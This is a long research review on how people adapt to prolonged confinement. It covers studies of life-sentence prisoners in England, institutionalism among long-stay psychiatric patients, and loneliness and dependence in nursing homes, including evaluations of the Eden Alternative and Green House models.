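| Missing little luxuries | 13.75 | 12.37 | 10.99 | 9.93 | 5.35 |
| Thinking about the crime (only men who admitted guilt) | 8.53 | 13.76 | 12.78 | 13.31 | 12.54 |

Hulley and colleagues published scores by stage for only some of the 39 problems, so the table is not a full ranking. But they found that largely the same problems ranked highest and lowest at every stage. Women's scores were consistently higher than men's, particularly for problems involving their children, and the women's worst problem was having to follow other people's rules and orders.

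Most scores fall, but some fall much more than others. Men late in their tariffs missed luxuries and social life much less than men at the beginning did, but they missed particular people and minded taking orders nearly as much. They seem to have got used to losing comforts more than to losing their families or their autonomy.

The lowest scores are mostly in the last column, which covers only about 20 men. Differences between stages were statistically significant for 14 of the 39 problems, and nearly all of these involved that group. The researchers had gone to three extra prisons to find men in open conditions at the end of their sentences. Prisoners in open prisons generally report milder problems, so some of the last drop in scores may come from better conditions rather than adaptation.

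Changes in sentencing also distort the comparison. Very early prisoners were eight times as likely to have a tariff of 20 years or more as prisoners who had already served theirs. Appeals probably explain much of the decline in prisoners' sense that their sentence is unfair, since 81 per cent of very early prisoners were appealing against their conviction or sentence, compared with 5 per cent of those who had served their tariff.

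### From fighting the sentence to swimming with the tide

In the first years, many prisoners could not take in a sentence that was often as long as they had been alive. Wright, Crewe and Hulley call this temporal vertigo. They argue that new prisoners defend themselves against their situation, for instance through suppression and denial, before they adapt to it. In interviews, prisoners said they took each day as it came because thinking about the whole term frightened them. They described killing time, treading water and "just existing".

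When asked whether he had any control over his life, a man two years into a 25-year minimum term answered, "You ain't got no control, unless you have got a set of keys." Prisoners further into their sentences also knew that officers held the keys, but they tended to think of control as control over themselves, such as how they reacted to provocation, whether they kept fit and what they studied. One man, 11 years into an 18-year minimum term, said that nobody but himself could make him mad.

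The prisoners also came to relate to time differently. Some planned around prayers or sporting events. One built muscle in winter and lost fat in summer, and organised meals and friendships around the gym. Many took up education or tried to become better people, often because they felt they owed it to the person they had killed.

*Swimming with the Tide* takes its title from a shift in how prisoners respond to very long sentences. Newer prisoners either trod water or tried to swim against the tide, denying what had happened or raging at what they could not change. Those who had served longer swam with it, accepting that they could not escape the sentence and putting their effort into what they could still influence.

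This is evidence of better functioning as well as lower distress, and the prisoners valued it. Johnson and Dobrzanska reached a similarly hopeful conclusion in *Mature Coping Among Life-Sentenced Inmates*. They interviewed life-sentence prisoners in the United States and found that the prisoners used whatever the prison legitimately offered to build a decent life with some autonomy, security and relationships. But they used a convenience sample and called their findings suggestive.

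The English interviews also contain signs that prisoners came to want fewer things. A man one year into his sentence said he missed only women and being able to see his family when he liked. Crewe and colleagues comment that prisoners had to play down their losses to treat the prison as home. When the researchers asked people how they had built a life in prison, most talked about making a new identity and few mentioned other people.

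Guilt also gave many of these prisoners something to work on. Some wanted to make amends, and one had met his victim's mother, who asked him not to waste his own life as well.

### Prisoners who are missing from the studies

The optimistic account comes from people who were still in prison and well enough to talk. Official data showed that 191 of the just over 1,000 men and women who met the study's criteria, nearly one in five, had been moved to secure psychiatric hospitals at some point in their sentences. Their illness may have had causes other than the sentence, but the study left out many of the people who coped worst. Crewe and colleagues acknowledge that they can explain only how those who cope do so. They estimate that about 40 per cent of those approached for an interview refused, with more refusals in high-security prisons and young offender institutions.

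Suicide is a more extreme case of the same difficulty. Feeling suicidal ranked last of the 39 problems, which is reassuring about the men who answered, but the survey could not include prisoners who had already killed themselves. Several interviewees said they would have killed themselves without their religious faith, and others described suicidal thoughts in the early years. A low average score is therefore compatible with a high suicide rate. Only records of deaths, compared with the number of people serving life, could show the actual rate.

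Release also removes people from the population being studied. Parole boards tend to release those who seem to have changed most, so the men still in prison after their minimum terms may be unusually troubled or risky. This bias could make adaptation look worse than it is.

Crewe's team later tried to trace everyone they had interviewed. *Life-Term Imprisonment From Young Adulthood* (Crewe, Hulley and Wright, 2024) reports that they re-interviewed 120 of the original 146 people between 2020 and 2023. These were 100 of the 110 still in custody and 20 of the 29 living in the community. The rate is high for such a long gap, and the repeat interviews let the researchers compare people with their earlier selves. The Prisons Research Centre at Cambridge expects a book on the results by mid-2027.

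### What coping may cost

Hulley and colleagues argue that a problem can stop hurting because the prisoner has become someone who no longer feels it, so falling severity scores don't show that prisoners are unharmed. One man's friends told him on a visit that he wasn't himself any more and was "just existing". He used to be there for people when they needed him, but now he didn't want to be around them. Other prisoners said that prison had made them colder or unable to trust anyone.

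People who adapted this way would want less, and they would function worse as soon as life required trust or affection. Hulley and colleagues cite a study by Liem and Kunst (2013) that found symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress disorder among people released after long imprisonment, along with distrust, trouble making decisions, disorientation in ordinary social settings and a sense of not belonging. Prison may not have caused these symptoms, because people convicted of serious violence have often had traumatic lives already and release is itself stressful. But the symptoms count against the idea that everyone returns to normal after release.

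Crewe's *‘Sedative Coping’, Contextual Maturity and Institutionalization Among Prisoners Serving Life Sentences* (2024) uses the follow-up interviews to connect the two sets of findings. Sedative coping means getting through the sentence by suppressing emotion. According to Russell Webster's summary of the article, *“Sedative coping” in life sentence prisoners*, most participants felt they had grown up and calmed down, and described themselves as kinder, more tolerant and less impulsive. But many had also become emotionally numb. One could no longer grieve about anything, and said that when he got bad news "the day just goes".

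Some of those released needed long periods alone, like those they had spent in their cells. Others wanted to feel close to their families and couldn't, or were overwhelmed when strong feelings came back. Only 20 released people took part in the follow-up, and Crewe treats the argument as exploratory. He suggests that long-term prisoners can develop a great deal as people and still be badly damaged, which seems the best reading of the evidence so far. The optimistic account is wrong to treat calm as proof that prisoners have lost nothing.

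### Hope of release

Nearly everyone in the English study could expect to be considered for release one day. Crewe and colleagues left out the 60 or so prisoners with whole-life tariffs, because having no possibility of release makes prison a quite different experience. Many of the coping methods in the study depend on an end date. Prisoners counted down to a move to a lower-security prison, or to having fewer than ten years left to serve. Most followed the rules because they wanted to get out as soon as possible.

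For *A Measure of Hope?*, Edgar, Vince and O'Brien (2025) asked long-term prisoners about hope through a survey and discussion groups. Participants described hope as motivation and agreed that it was stronger when they felt able to affect what happened to them. They drew it from family, faith, appeals, progress through the system and seeing other people released. They lost it during years of what they called dead time, or when officials changed the requirements for progress without a clear reason. The Prison Reform Trust, which published the report, campaigns for changes to sentencing, and the participants were volunteers. But their answers suggest that a release date helps only if prisoners believe their own efforts count towards it.

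The European Court of Human Rights gave hope legal weight in *Vinter v United Kingdom* (2013). It held that a life sentence is inhuman or degrading if the prisoner has no prospect of release and no possibility of review, partly because such a punishment stays the same however much the prisoner changes. The Court required states to have a real way of reconsidering whether a prisoner still needs to be in prison, but it did not require them to release anybody. The judgment concerns what states owe prisoners and doesn't establish how much worse people feel without hope.

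The 18 American men serving life without parole offer some evidence on whether people adapt when they cannot expect release. They were 55 to 73 years old and had served 20 to 37 years. Their worst problems were missing little luxuries, social life and somebody they loved, much like those of prisoners who could expect release. Feeling suicidal was still their least severe problem. Unlike British men serving life, they did not rate being afraid of dying before release among their least severe problems. Eighteen men who had survived at least two decades cannot represent everyone who began such a sentence, but they show that some people reach a bearable life with almost no prospect of leaving.

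### The Italian petition to be executed

In 2007, several hundred Italian prisoners serving life sentences asked the country's president to have them executed. If they meant it, they thought their lives were worse than death, even though the state fed and housed them.

Italy had no death penalty, so the petitioners knew that the president could not grant the request. They risked little by signing, and doing so drew public attention to life imprisonment. The petition is therefore weak evidence that any particular signatory would have accepted execution. The signatories were also self-selected, and other prisoners serving life sentences did not sign.

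Their staying alive doesn't show that they were insincere either. Someone may think death would be better and still be afraid of dying, have religious objections to suicide, or not want to hurt their family.

One of the English interviewees shows how unstable such judgments can be. While awaiting trial, she told an officer that she would kill herself if she got life, because she could not cope with it. After her conviction, she found strength she had not known she had. Four years into a 22-year tariff she was coping, though suicidal thoughts returned whenever she considered the sentence as a whole. The Italians' view deserves more weight than her first one because they were speaking from experience and she was predicting what prison would be like. But her answer also depended on whether she was thinking about the current day or all the years ahead, and a petition against life imprisonment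 prompts people to think about all the years.

The petition shows that some people with long experience of secure, provisioned confinement said publicly that it was worse than death. It cannot show how many others agreed, or whether the signatories felt that way on an ordinary day. The questionnaires do not settle this either, because they covered the severity of prisoners' problems and had no question about whether prisoners were glad to be alive.

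## Institutionalism: apathy in long-stay psychiatric hospitals

Many patients in mid-twentieth-century mental hospitals seemed to have withdrawn further than the life-sentence prisoners in Crewe's follow-up who had become emotionally numb. They hardly spoke, did nothing for hours and had no wish to go home. Psychiatrists called this apathy, loss of initiative and reluctance to leave "institutionalism", and attributed it to long residence in an institution.

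It is difficult to tell how much of the apathy came from the hospital, and psychiatrists argued about it for decades. Most long-stay patients had schizophrenia, dementia or an intellectual disability, and schizophrenia can make people apathetic wherever they live.

### Barton's institutional neurosis

Russell Barton gave the condition its best-known name in *Institutional Neurosis* (1959). Barton observed that after two years in a mental hospital many patients were apathetic and submissive. They had lost interest in most things that did not concern them personally, seemed unable to plan ahead and sometimes had a characteristic posture and way of walking. Some showed no resentment even at harsh or unfair orders. Liberakis (1977), in *Some Factors Predisposing to Institutionalism in Chronic Psychiatric Patients*, lists the seven probable causes that Barton gave:

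- loss of contact with the outside world;
- enforced idleness and loss of responsibility;
- bossy doctors and nurses;
- loss of friends, possessions and personal events;
- drugs;
- the atmosphere of the ward;
- loss of prospects outside the institution.

A later edition added brutality, browbeating and teasing. But even a hospital with no cruel or bossy nurses could leave its patients with nothing to do and no life to go back to.

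Barton did not think institutions were the only cause. Jha (1972) explains in *Institutional neurosis* that the word "institutional" marks where doctors first recognised the condition. Not everyone in an institution developed it, and hermits, pensioners living alone and some housewives probably had similar symptoms. Liberakis finds an early parallel in John Cassian's description of young monks, mostly those living in isolation, who became listless and wandered aimlessly in and out of their cells. Cassian called this acedia and recommended manual work as the cure. These examples suggest that isolation and idleness may matter more than the institution itself.

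### Apathy with other causes

Psychiatrists call symptoms of schizophrenia that add to ordinary experience, such as delusions, positive or "florid". Negative symptoms are losses, such as flat emotion, little speech and little motivation. Severe negative symptoms and institutionalism can look the same on a ward, though they differ in cause. Apathy caused by the illness should also appear in people who have spent little time in hospital, whereas apathy caused by the hospital should lessen when life there improves.

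Depression can also make someone slow, silent and solitary. But a depressed person usually feels sad, guilty or hopeless, while an institutionalised person is typically indifferent. A nurse who rates only how withdrawn a patient is cannot tell the two apart, so studies that rely on such ratings may count some depressed patients as institutionalised.

The word "institutionalism" has caused confusion. Liberakis separates three things that writers have used it for: dependence on the hospital, adaptation to its customs, and an impoverishment of feeling, thought and activity. A patient can have one without the others. *Understanding psychiatric institutionalization* (Chow and Priebe, 2013) retells the case of Samuel, who lived in a large hospital in Northern Ireland for 36 years. The hospital held him against his will for the first 25, and after that he refused to leave because he was happy there.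 In his last ten years he went regularly to church and did gardening and other odd jobs for fellow churchgoers. He was attached to the hospital but doesn't sound apathetic.

### Wing and Brown's three hospitals

The most careful attempt to separate the hospital's effects from those of the illness began in 1960, when John Wing and George Brown surveyed women with schizophrenia in three English mental hospitals. *Social Treatment of Chronic Schizophrenia* (1961) reports the first comparison, and their book *Institutionalism and Schizophrenia* (1970) follows the hospitals until 1968.

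To measure each woman's social environment, the researchers used an inventory of her personal possessions and recorded how often she had contact with staff, how often she moved from place to place during the day and what she did in her waking hours. Nurses completed questionnaires about her and described her to a sociologist. The researchers also measured what they called clinical poverty, a combination of social withdrawal, flat emotion and poverty of speech, and assessed florid symptoms separately.

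In 1960 the women in the hospital with the richest social life had the fewest negative symptoms, and the women with the least to do and the least contact with the outside world were the most unwell. This fits Barton's theory, but either of two practices would produce the same correlation even if the wards did no harm. Nurses may stop talking to a woman who never answers, and a hospital may put its most withdrawn patients on its barest wards.

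So Wing and Brown repeated the surveys at Mapperley and Severalls in 1962 and at all three hospitals in 1964, interviewing every patient who was still there (Wing, 1970, *Changes in patients and environment, 1960–1964*). To guard against seeing what they hoped to see, they did not look up their earlier notes and had a different person count the patients' possessions each time. The nurses who rated a patient were also usually different.

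They tested several predictions. If conditions improved, negative symptoms should improve too, especially in the women whose own circumstances had changed. Florid symptoms should respond less. Attitudes to discharge should not change, and any clinical improvement should be independent of changes in medication.

Social conditions improved in all three hospitals between 1960 and 1964, and the women's negative symptoms eased. According to *Inpatient care 50 years after the process of deinstitutionalisation*, the best predictor of improvement was a reduction in the time a woman spent doing nothing. Florid symptoms did not improve in the same way. Liberakis reports that a woman's improvement was not significantly related to her age, her marital status or her father's occupation. In a review of the book, G. M. Carstairs adds that neither medication nor the women's original clinical state could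 account for the improvement.

#### Why the change over time matters

Finding that two things change together over time is better evidence than a correlation in a single survey, because many rival explanations involve things that don't change. The severity of a woman's illness on arrival, her schooling and her age when she fell ill may all affect how withdrawn she is, but none of them changed between 1960 and 1964. If the most withdrawn patients had merely ended up on the bleakest wards, giving them more to do should have made little difference.

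The extra activity could be a result of recovery rather than its cause, since a woman whose illness eases for other reasons will probably find more to do. Wing and Brown were observing reforms that the hospitals had made, and nobody had randomly assigned women to receive them. Nurses who believed in the reforms may also have rated everyone more favourably, though such leniency should have lowered the ratings for florid symptoms as well. Carstairs considers whether such improvements might come simply from staff expecting more of patients, and thinks this could help for a while but would be unlikely to keep working for years.

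Other evidence suggests that even severe deterioration could be partly reversible. Liberakis describes 27 middle-aged or elderly women with schizophrenia in a Swedish mental hospital, of whom 13 were mute or nearly so and 20 wet themselves. They improved with habit training, social therapy and drugs. Because the staff used all of these together, the improvement can't be credited to social therapy alone.

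The concluding chapter of *Institutionalism and schizophrenia* (Wing, 1970) attributes "a substantial proportion, though by no means all" of long-stay patients' morbidity to their environment. *Institutionalism and Schizophrenia 30 Years on* (Curson, Pantelis and colleagues, 1992) describes the same results more cautiously, as a weak causal relationship in a proportion of the patients.

### Reluctance to leave

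Wing and Brown used the word "institutionalism" mainly for patients' growing acceptance of hospital life. In an earlier study of long-stay men in two English hospitals, Wing had found that those who had been there longest were the least favourable to leaving, even after allowing for age and symptoms. But their symptoms were not correspondingly worse, and only one item of ward behaviour was linked to length of stay. The hospital seemed to have changed what these men wanted more than how ill they were. Wing could not exclude a rapid deterioration in the first two years, when Barton's account would lead us to expect it.

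The women in the three hospitals showed the same pattern. In *The nature of institutionalism in mental hospitals*, Wing (1970) calls this gradual acceptance of a life apart from the community the central feature of institutionalism. Liberakis notes that the women who had stayed longest in the three-hospital study were also more withdrawn and lived in poorer social conditions, and that Wing and Brown found these factors hard to separate.

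A simpler explanation for the attitudes is that patients who badly want to leave a hospital may try harder to get out, and their relatives may be readier to take them. If so, the patients still there after 20 years will include an unusual number who never much wanted to go, even if nobody has changed his mind. Allowing for age and symptoms does not rule this out. Researchers could do so only by asking the same patients repeatedly, from admission onwards, whether they wanted to leave.

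Curson and colleagues studied a fourth British hospital in 1990 and found no relation between length of stay and reluctance to leave. By then, hospitals in Britain and the United States had discharged more than half a million long-stay patients, so those who remained may have been quite different from the patients Wing had met. Still, the result makes it hard to treat growing reluctance to leave as a general rule in hospitals.

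### The case that the illness is responsible

Wing and Brown themselves noticed that some patients looked institutionalised on the day they arrived. The strongest challenge to their conclusion came from *Institutionalization and the Defects of Schizophrenia* (1981). Johnstone, Owens and colleagues traced 120 people with schizophrenia five to nine years after discharge and compared them with 510 inpatients they had assessed earlier. After allowing for age and length of illness, they found no difference in positive symptoms, negative symptoms or behaviour. They concluded that the disabilities of chronic schizophrenia were part of the disease and that any effects of institutionalisation were relatively small.

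The inpatients did perform worse on cognitive tests, although Chow and Priebe mistakenly cite this study as evidence of no cognitive difference. The difference became central to the dispute. In *Institutionalization and the defects of schizophrenia*, a letter to the *British Journal of Psychiatry*, Katona (1982) argued that the inpatients were simply the people who had been too disabled to leave. Katona also objected that nurses had rated the inpatients' behaviour while relatives had rated that of the discharged patients, so the ratings might not be comparable.

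Johnstone and colleagues replied that interviewers had completed the behavioural schedule in both groups, using information from whoever regularly looked after the patient. They agreed that the discharged patients had probably been healthier at some stage, since doctors had thought them fit to leave. But that makes the result more striking, because if hospitals cause much of the apathy, people who began with an advantage and then lived outside hospital for years should have been doing better than the inpatients. They did better only on the cognitive tests. Johnstone and colleagues left open whether this cognitive gap existed before the illness, arose early in it and prevented discharge, or came from long hospital care.

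This is good evidence against a large effect of living in a hospital as such, but weaker evidence against an effect of idleness, because Johnstone and colleagues compared people by where they lived. Someone who sits at home all day without work or visitors may be little better off than someone who sits on a ward. The discharged patients had also spent time in hospital, so some of its effects may have persisted after they left.

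Curson and colleagues studied the fourth hospital with Wing and Brown's own instruments, which makes their study a closer test. They found a much weaker association between social and clinical poverty than in 1960. Four-fifths of the patients did nothing for more than five hours a day. The patients were idler than those in the least stimulating of the original three hospitals, despite having many more nurses per patient, but their illness was no more severe.

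If idleness were a powerful cause of apathy, these patients should have been worse than the women of 1960. The simplest interpretation is that Wing and Brown's effect is smaller or less general than it had seemed. There are two other possible explanations, but both came after the result. A correlation may have been hard to detect because nearly all the patients were idle, and better treatment since 1960 might have hidden some of the damage. The study also shows that a hospital can hire many more nurses without giving its patients more to do.

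### What happened to patients who moved out

When governments began closing the old hospitals, researchers could follow long-stay patients into new homes, as the Team for the Assessment of Psychiatric Services did in North London. Chow and Priebe summarise its findings together with those of a similar study in Berlin. The discharged patients were more satisfied with their living conditions, made friends, including some they could confide in, and learned domestic and other practical skills. Their clinical state and problems of social behaviour did not change.

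So patients' lives could improve without their symptoms easing. Someone who speaks and feels little can still prefer a flat to a ward and have a friend to visit. The findings also suggest that, by the time the hospitals closed, either most of the remaining symptoms did not depend on the hospital or the damage it had done was permanent.

Moving out did not always bring these benefits. In Canada, many former patients went to foster or boarding homes, which critics called "the new back wards". They generally did not work while living there. H. B. M. Murphy and colleagues, whose research Liberakis reviews, found that symptoms improved in these homes but social skills rarely did, nearly the reverse of the London and Berlin results.

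Liberakis's own survey in Newfoundland covered 274 patients in hospital-supervised boarding homes and 50 long-stay patients on the hospital's wards. On a scale of social withdrawal, 29.6 per cent of the boarding-home patients had institutionalism, compared with 80 per cent of those on the wards. Much of this gap may have existed before anyone moved, because hospitals tend to send out their healthier patients and keep the most disabled.

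In the survey, institutionalism was more common among patients with low intelligence, little education, or difficulties with hearing, speech, walking or using their hands. Liberakis suggests that such handicaps matter because they make it harder to communicate and keep busy. On a ward with few activities, a deaf patient would be worse off than one who could chat to the others.

A later Swedish study, *Aging of severely mentally ill patients*, compared people who first entered psychiatric care before and after a national reorganisation. As the patients aged, staff rated the earlier group's social, occupational and psychological functioning as poorer, and that group needed more support. According to the study, harm from long hospital stays may partly explain the difference. It can only be a partial explanation because the two groups also belonged to different generations of patients and treatment.

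### Present meanings of institutionalisation

Few psychiatric patients in Western countries now spend decades in one hospital, and writers use "institutionalisation" more broadly than Barton did. Chow and Priebe reviewed 61 papers from 11 countries and found four meanings: the buildings themselves, the laws and policies that restrict patients, the paternalism of staff responsible for them, and patients' adaptation to institutional care. Few papers have discussed this adaptation since the 1960s.

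These other meanings can apply to people who live in ordinary flats. A community team may visit a patient who has not asked for help, and a court or doctor may require treatment outside hospital. A patient's legal status also does not determine how free he feels. In one study that Chow and Priebe describe, about a third of voluntary patients felt coerced into hospital, and half of those still felt coerced into treatment a month later.

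Some researchers think institutions are coming back in new forms. *Services for people with complex psychosis* describes a study of nine European countries, where the number of psychiatric beds fell between 2002 and 2006, while the number of psychiatric patients in secure hospitals, supported housing and prisons rose in most of them. But the new supported housing is not typically institutional. A person with a tenancy and a support worker lives under far less control than a patient on a locked ward, and counting both as institutionalised hides the features that Barton and Wing thought caused the harm.

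### How much of the apathy the setting can explain

Wing's "substantial proportion" and Johnstone's "relatively small" effect could both be right if idleness makes apathy worse at home as well as on a ward. Wing and Brown studied what happened when patients had more to do, whereas Johnstone and colleagues studied whether patients were better off outside hospital.

Illness and setting can also interact. Wing and Brown expected the basic symptoms of schizophrenia to vary with social conditions, much as a damp flat can worsen a person's asthma without having caused it. In that case, an empty ward could make a patient with schizophrenia much more withdrawn but affect someone without the illness far less. Almost everyone in the main studies had schizophrenia, so the studies cannot show how healthy people would respond to the same ward.

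The evidence does not give an exact percentage, but the setting probably explains a minority of the apathy in long-stay patients with schizophrenia, and a larger share in those whose days are emptiest. It is unlikely to explain much more, because discharged patients' negative symptoms were no milder and the idle patients of 1990 were no more ill than the women of 1960. But if it explained none of the apathy, the improvements between 1960 and 1964 would be unexplained, particularly their link with time spent doing nothing.

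## Loneliness, helplessness and boredom in nursing homes

When the old psychiatric hospitals closed, many long-stay patients moved out into ordinary homes. People who enter nursing homes mostly move in the opposite direction. They give up their own homes because they have become too frail or confused to manage there, and staff take over their meals, medicines and washing. Bill Thomas, an American geriatrician, designed his reforms around three complaints that this care does little about:

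- loneliness: having less company, or less close company, than one wants;
- helplessness: having other people do and decide everything, with no chance to be useful to anyone;
- boredom: living through days that have no variety and hold nothing worth doing.

A nurse can cure a widow's chest infection without relieving her loneliness, and a good lunch relieves boredom for only an hour. Extra help can even make helplessness worse, because it leaves residents with less to do for themselves.

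Residents live among dozens of other people, but *How Elderly Residents in Nursing Homes Handle Loneliness* notes that people can feel lonely with others in the room. It traces residents' loneliness to the deaths of family and friends, trouble settling in, and disabilities that make conversation difficult. New friendships may not last long. *Impact of Virtual Reality–Based Group Activities on Activity Level and Well-Being* cites a study of 690 nursing-home residents whose median survival was about 2.2 years.

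Loneliness, helplessness and boredom also overlap. *The role of context and the interpersonal experience of loneliness* reports that residents felt lonely when they could no longer take part in activities that had been important to them.

### How many residents are lonely

The most widely used estimate comes from *What is the prevalence of loneliness amongst older people* (Gardiner, Laud and colleagues, 2020), which pooled studies from 13 articles with 5,115 participants. It estimated that 61 per cent of care home residents were at least moderately lonely and 35 per cent were severely lonely.

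The results behind these averages varied widely. Estimates of moderate loneliness ranged from 31 to 100 per cent, and the researchers calculated that a new study could find anything from 9 to 100 per cent. Seven of the studies relied on a single question, such as whether the resident ever felt lonely, and the researchers counted people who answered "sometimes" as moderately lonely. Many fairly contented people would give that answer, so the 61 per cent figure does not mean that most residents are miserable.

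A newer German survey, *Prevalence and determinants of loneliness among the oldest old*, found that nearly 50 per cent of very old people in institutions were moderately or severely lonely, compared with about 25 per cent of those in private homes. *A Narrative Review of Loneliness and Brain Health in Older Adults* reports loneliness in about 36 per cent of people in long-term care in Finland, with little change between 2011 and 2017, and in 56 per cent of Norwegian residents without cognitive impairment. *Prevalence of loneliness amongst older people in high-income countries* (Chawla, Kunonga and colleagues, 2021) estimated that 28.5 per cent of older people in those countries were lonely. A reasonable guess is that about half of residents are lonely at least some of the time, up to twice the rate among older people at home.

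The homes probably don't cause all of this difference. The narrative review also reports that the loneliest older people were more likely to enter a nursing home within four years, so some residents were lonely before they arrived. Most of the studies that Gardiner and colleagues pooled left out people with dementia. *Prevalence of loneliness and social isolation among individuals with mild cognitive impairment or dementia* puts the rate of loneliness among people with dementia at 42.7 per cent.

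More visitors may not be enough to relieve residents' loneliness. *Loneliness and Psychosocial Well-Being in Nursing Homes* also measured existential loneliness, roughly a sense of being alone in life even when other people are present. Residents who were more dependent and less active felt more of it, but regular visits made no clear difference. The questionnaire was not very reliable, so these findings are tentative. The researchers suggest that residents may feel lonely partly because other people organise their lives.

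### How kind help makes people less able

The psychologist Margret Baltes observed that nursing-home staff attended to residents who acted dependent and ignored those who did things for themselves. She called this the dependency-support script. *The distinctiveness of human aging II*, which describes her work with Hans-Werner Wahl, explains that staff often treat older people as needing help whether or not they do, and that this can lead them to need it.

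Suppose, for example, that a resident can dress herself, but it takes her 25 minutes because she has a stiff shoulder. An aide could dress her in six minutes, and has seven other people to get to breakfast.

On Monday a resident starts buttoning her blouse alone. The aide looks in, sees that she is managing and goes next door to help someone who isn't. The resident speaks to nobody for half an hour and gets to breakfast late. On Tuesday her shoulder hurts and she asks for help. The aide comes straight away, chats about her grandchildren while doing up the buttons, and gets her to breakfast on time. If the resident is lonely, the conversation may matter more to her than the help with dressing.

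After a few weeks, the aide starts dressing the resident without asking. Because the resident no longer stretches her arm into a sleeve each morning, her shoulder gets stiffer, and eventually she can't dress herself. Her care plan then lists her as needing full help with dressing, which is now accurate. The aide has been kind throughout, and helping was sensible on any single morning.

Observation alone cannot prove that this help causes the decline, because frail people lose abilities anyway and staff may be responding to losses they can see coming. Changing what staff do is a better test. *A Systematic Review of Interventions to Change Staff Care Practices* (Low, Fletcher and colleagues, 2015) includes a trial in which aides spent longer on morning care after retraining, and residents showed more autonomy and less anger. *A realist review of the contribution of person-centred cultures*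 finds support in seven documents for the idea that staff who encourage independence help residents keep their abilities and can ease depression.

Residents seem able to accept help and still feel in charge, provided they decide when they want it, so staff need not refuse to help. A resident might prefer to let an aide dress her and save her energy for a visit from her sister. *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents’ Experiences* found that residents with more autonomy had greater wellbeing, across countries and ages, and were also more willing to rely on staff.

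The most famous experiment on this subject is Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin's *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976). In a Connecticut nursing home, the administrator told residents on one floor that they were responsible for themselves, and they were given choices and a plant to look after. On another floor, the administrator stressed the staff's responsibility, and staff watered the plants. A follow-up reported fewer deaths in the first group, but a later correction called that result "only marginally significant", according to McKnight's *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month’s LeadingAge conference?* The World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* lists only 45 respondents. Because each treatment was given to a single floor, any other difference between the floors could have produced the results.

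### The Eden Alternative

Thomas founded the Eden Alternative in 1992 to improve care in a single 80-bed home. According to *Meeting the demographic challenges ahead*, Eden homes bring in animals, indoor plants and visiting children, and leave as many decisions as possible to residents and the staff who look after them. When *Time* described Fir Lane, an Eden home in Washington state, it had 40 birds, 25 rabbits, 12 cats, four dogs, a children's day-care centre and committees on which residents helped to run the home. Feeding a rabbit is meant to give a resident something to look after, and the animals and children are meant to make the day less predictable.

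Early reports were very favourable. The Center for Health Design (2003) describes a two-year project in five Texas homes with 734 beds, where incidents of difficult behaviour fell by 60 per cent and early-stage pressure sores by 57 per cent. But the organisers had recruited people willing to develop the programme, and keen managers might have improved their homes without it. The project did not confirm all of Thomas's findings, as its own summary, *Eden Alternative*, acknowledges.

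Coleman, Looney and colleagues (2002), in *The Eden Alternative*, compared two nursing homes run by the same organisation. One adopted Eden in November 1998 and the other continued as before. After a year they found no benefit in cognition, everyday functioning, survival, infections or cost. More residents in the Eden home had fallen in the previous month or had nutritional problems, even after adjusting for differences at the start. More also had prescriptions for sleeping drugs, though fewer had prescriptions for anxiety. The Eden home also had higher staff turnover.

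This counts against the claim that Eden quickly makes people healthier. It is weaker evidence about loneliness, helplessness and boredom, because none of the reported measures covered them. But Coleman and colleagues observed that many staff and residents seemed to benefit, and thought a year might be too short. Because the study compared only one home with one other, a bad winter or a change of manager could also have affected the comparison.

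Evidence is mixed on whether the Eden Alternative reduces the loneliness, helplessness and boredom that Thomas identified. Kier and Davis, in *Implementing the Eden Alternative on a VA Dementia Care Unit*, cite a study in which loneliness and boredom fell. *Meeting the demographic challenges ahead* mentions reductions in boredom and helplessness but not in loneliness. Clemens, Aelick and colleagues (2022), in *Home‐ and community‐level predictors of social connection in nursing home residents*, found two Eden studies that met their criteria. One reported no change in loneliness among residents of a veterans' home, and the other reported no significant change in social engagement. Clemens and colleagues also describe a study in which a resident dog made residents more sociable at first, but their behaviour had returned to its earlier level by 22 weeks.

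The published accounts of these studies also do not make clear how staff put the philosophy into practice, according to *Interventions to address social connectedness and loneliness for older adults*. A home could buy parrots without letting residents choose when to get up, and that kind of choice is the part of the philosophy most relevant to helplessness.

### Green House homes

Thomas's later model, the Green House, changes the building and the staff's jobs as well. About ten people live in a self-contained house. Each has a private bedroom and bathroom, and they share a kitchen, a dining area and outdoor space. The house has no nurses' station, medication cart or public address system. Nursing assistants have much wider responsibilities and work under an administrator called a guide, while nurses, doctors and therapists visit. Residents control their own schedules. The first homes opened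 in 2003, and there were nearly 400 by 2024, according to an updated version of UW–Madison School of Nursing's *What Makes a Green House Home?* (2015).

*Resident outcomes in small-house nursing homes* (Rosalie Kane and colleagues, 2007) evaluated the first four small houses, in Tupelo, Mississippi, which held 40 people at a time. Over two years, the study compared their residents with 40 randomly selected residents of Cedars, the nursing home that had set up the houses, and 40 from Trinity, a traditional home with the same owner.

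The Commonwealth Fund's *In the Literature*, a summary from one of the study's funders, reports that Green House residents rated their quality of life higher than Cedars residents did on seven of 11 measures and higher than Trinity residents did on four. They scored no lower than either group on any measure. Cedars is a doubtful comparison because some of its residents had moved to the Green Houses, and those who remained may have been less healthy or less adaptable. The smaller advantage over Trinity is probably closer to the real effect.

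Companionship improved less clearly than other parts of life. Green House residents scored higher on relationships than residents at Cedars, but Clemens and colleagues note that their scores were not statistically significantly different from those at Trinity. Green House residents went on more outings but attended fewer organised activities, and they got no more visits or telephone calls.

Clinical assessments showed less depression, less bed rest and less loss of function in the Green Houses than in either comparison home. We would expect less loss of function if staff had stopped doing so much for residents. However, residents' own reports of their health and of how well they could wash, dress and feed themselves did not differ between the homes, and incontinence was more common in the Green Houses than in one of the comparison homes.

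#### Larger studies and the problem of selection

Nobody assigned residents to Green Houses at random, and nursing homes that can afford to build them may already be better run. *Green House Adoption and Nursing Home Quality* (Afendulis, Caudry and colleagues, 2016) partly addressed this problem by comparing changes over time in 15 nursing homes that adopted the model with changes in 223 matched homes that did not. Green House residents had fewer hospital readmissions, and fewer of them were bedridden or had catheters or pressure ulcers.

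But these gains disappeared when the researchers looked at each organisation as a whole, including residents in its older units. The older units may have got worse, perhaps because managers moved their best staff to the new houses. Or healthier residents may have been more likely to move, which would make the houses look better and the older units worse even if nobody's health had changed. Medicare spending shows a similar pattern. Grabowski, Afendulis and colleagues (2016) found in *Impact Green House Adoption Medicare Spending and Utilization* that hospital-insurance spending fell by $7,746 a year for each Green House resident, but rose in the older units, which offset part of the saving.

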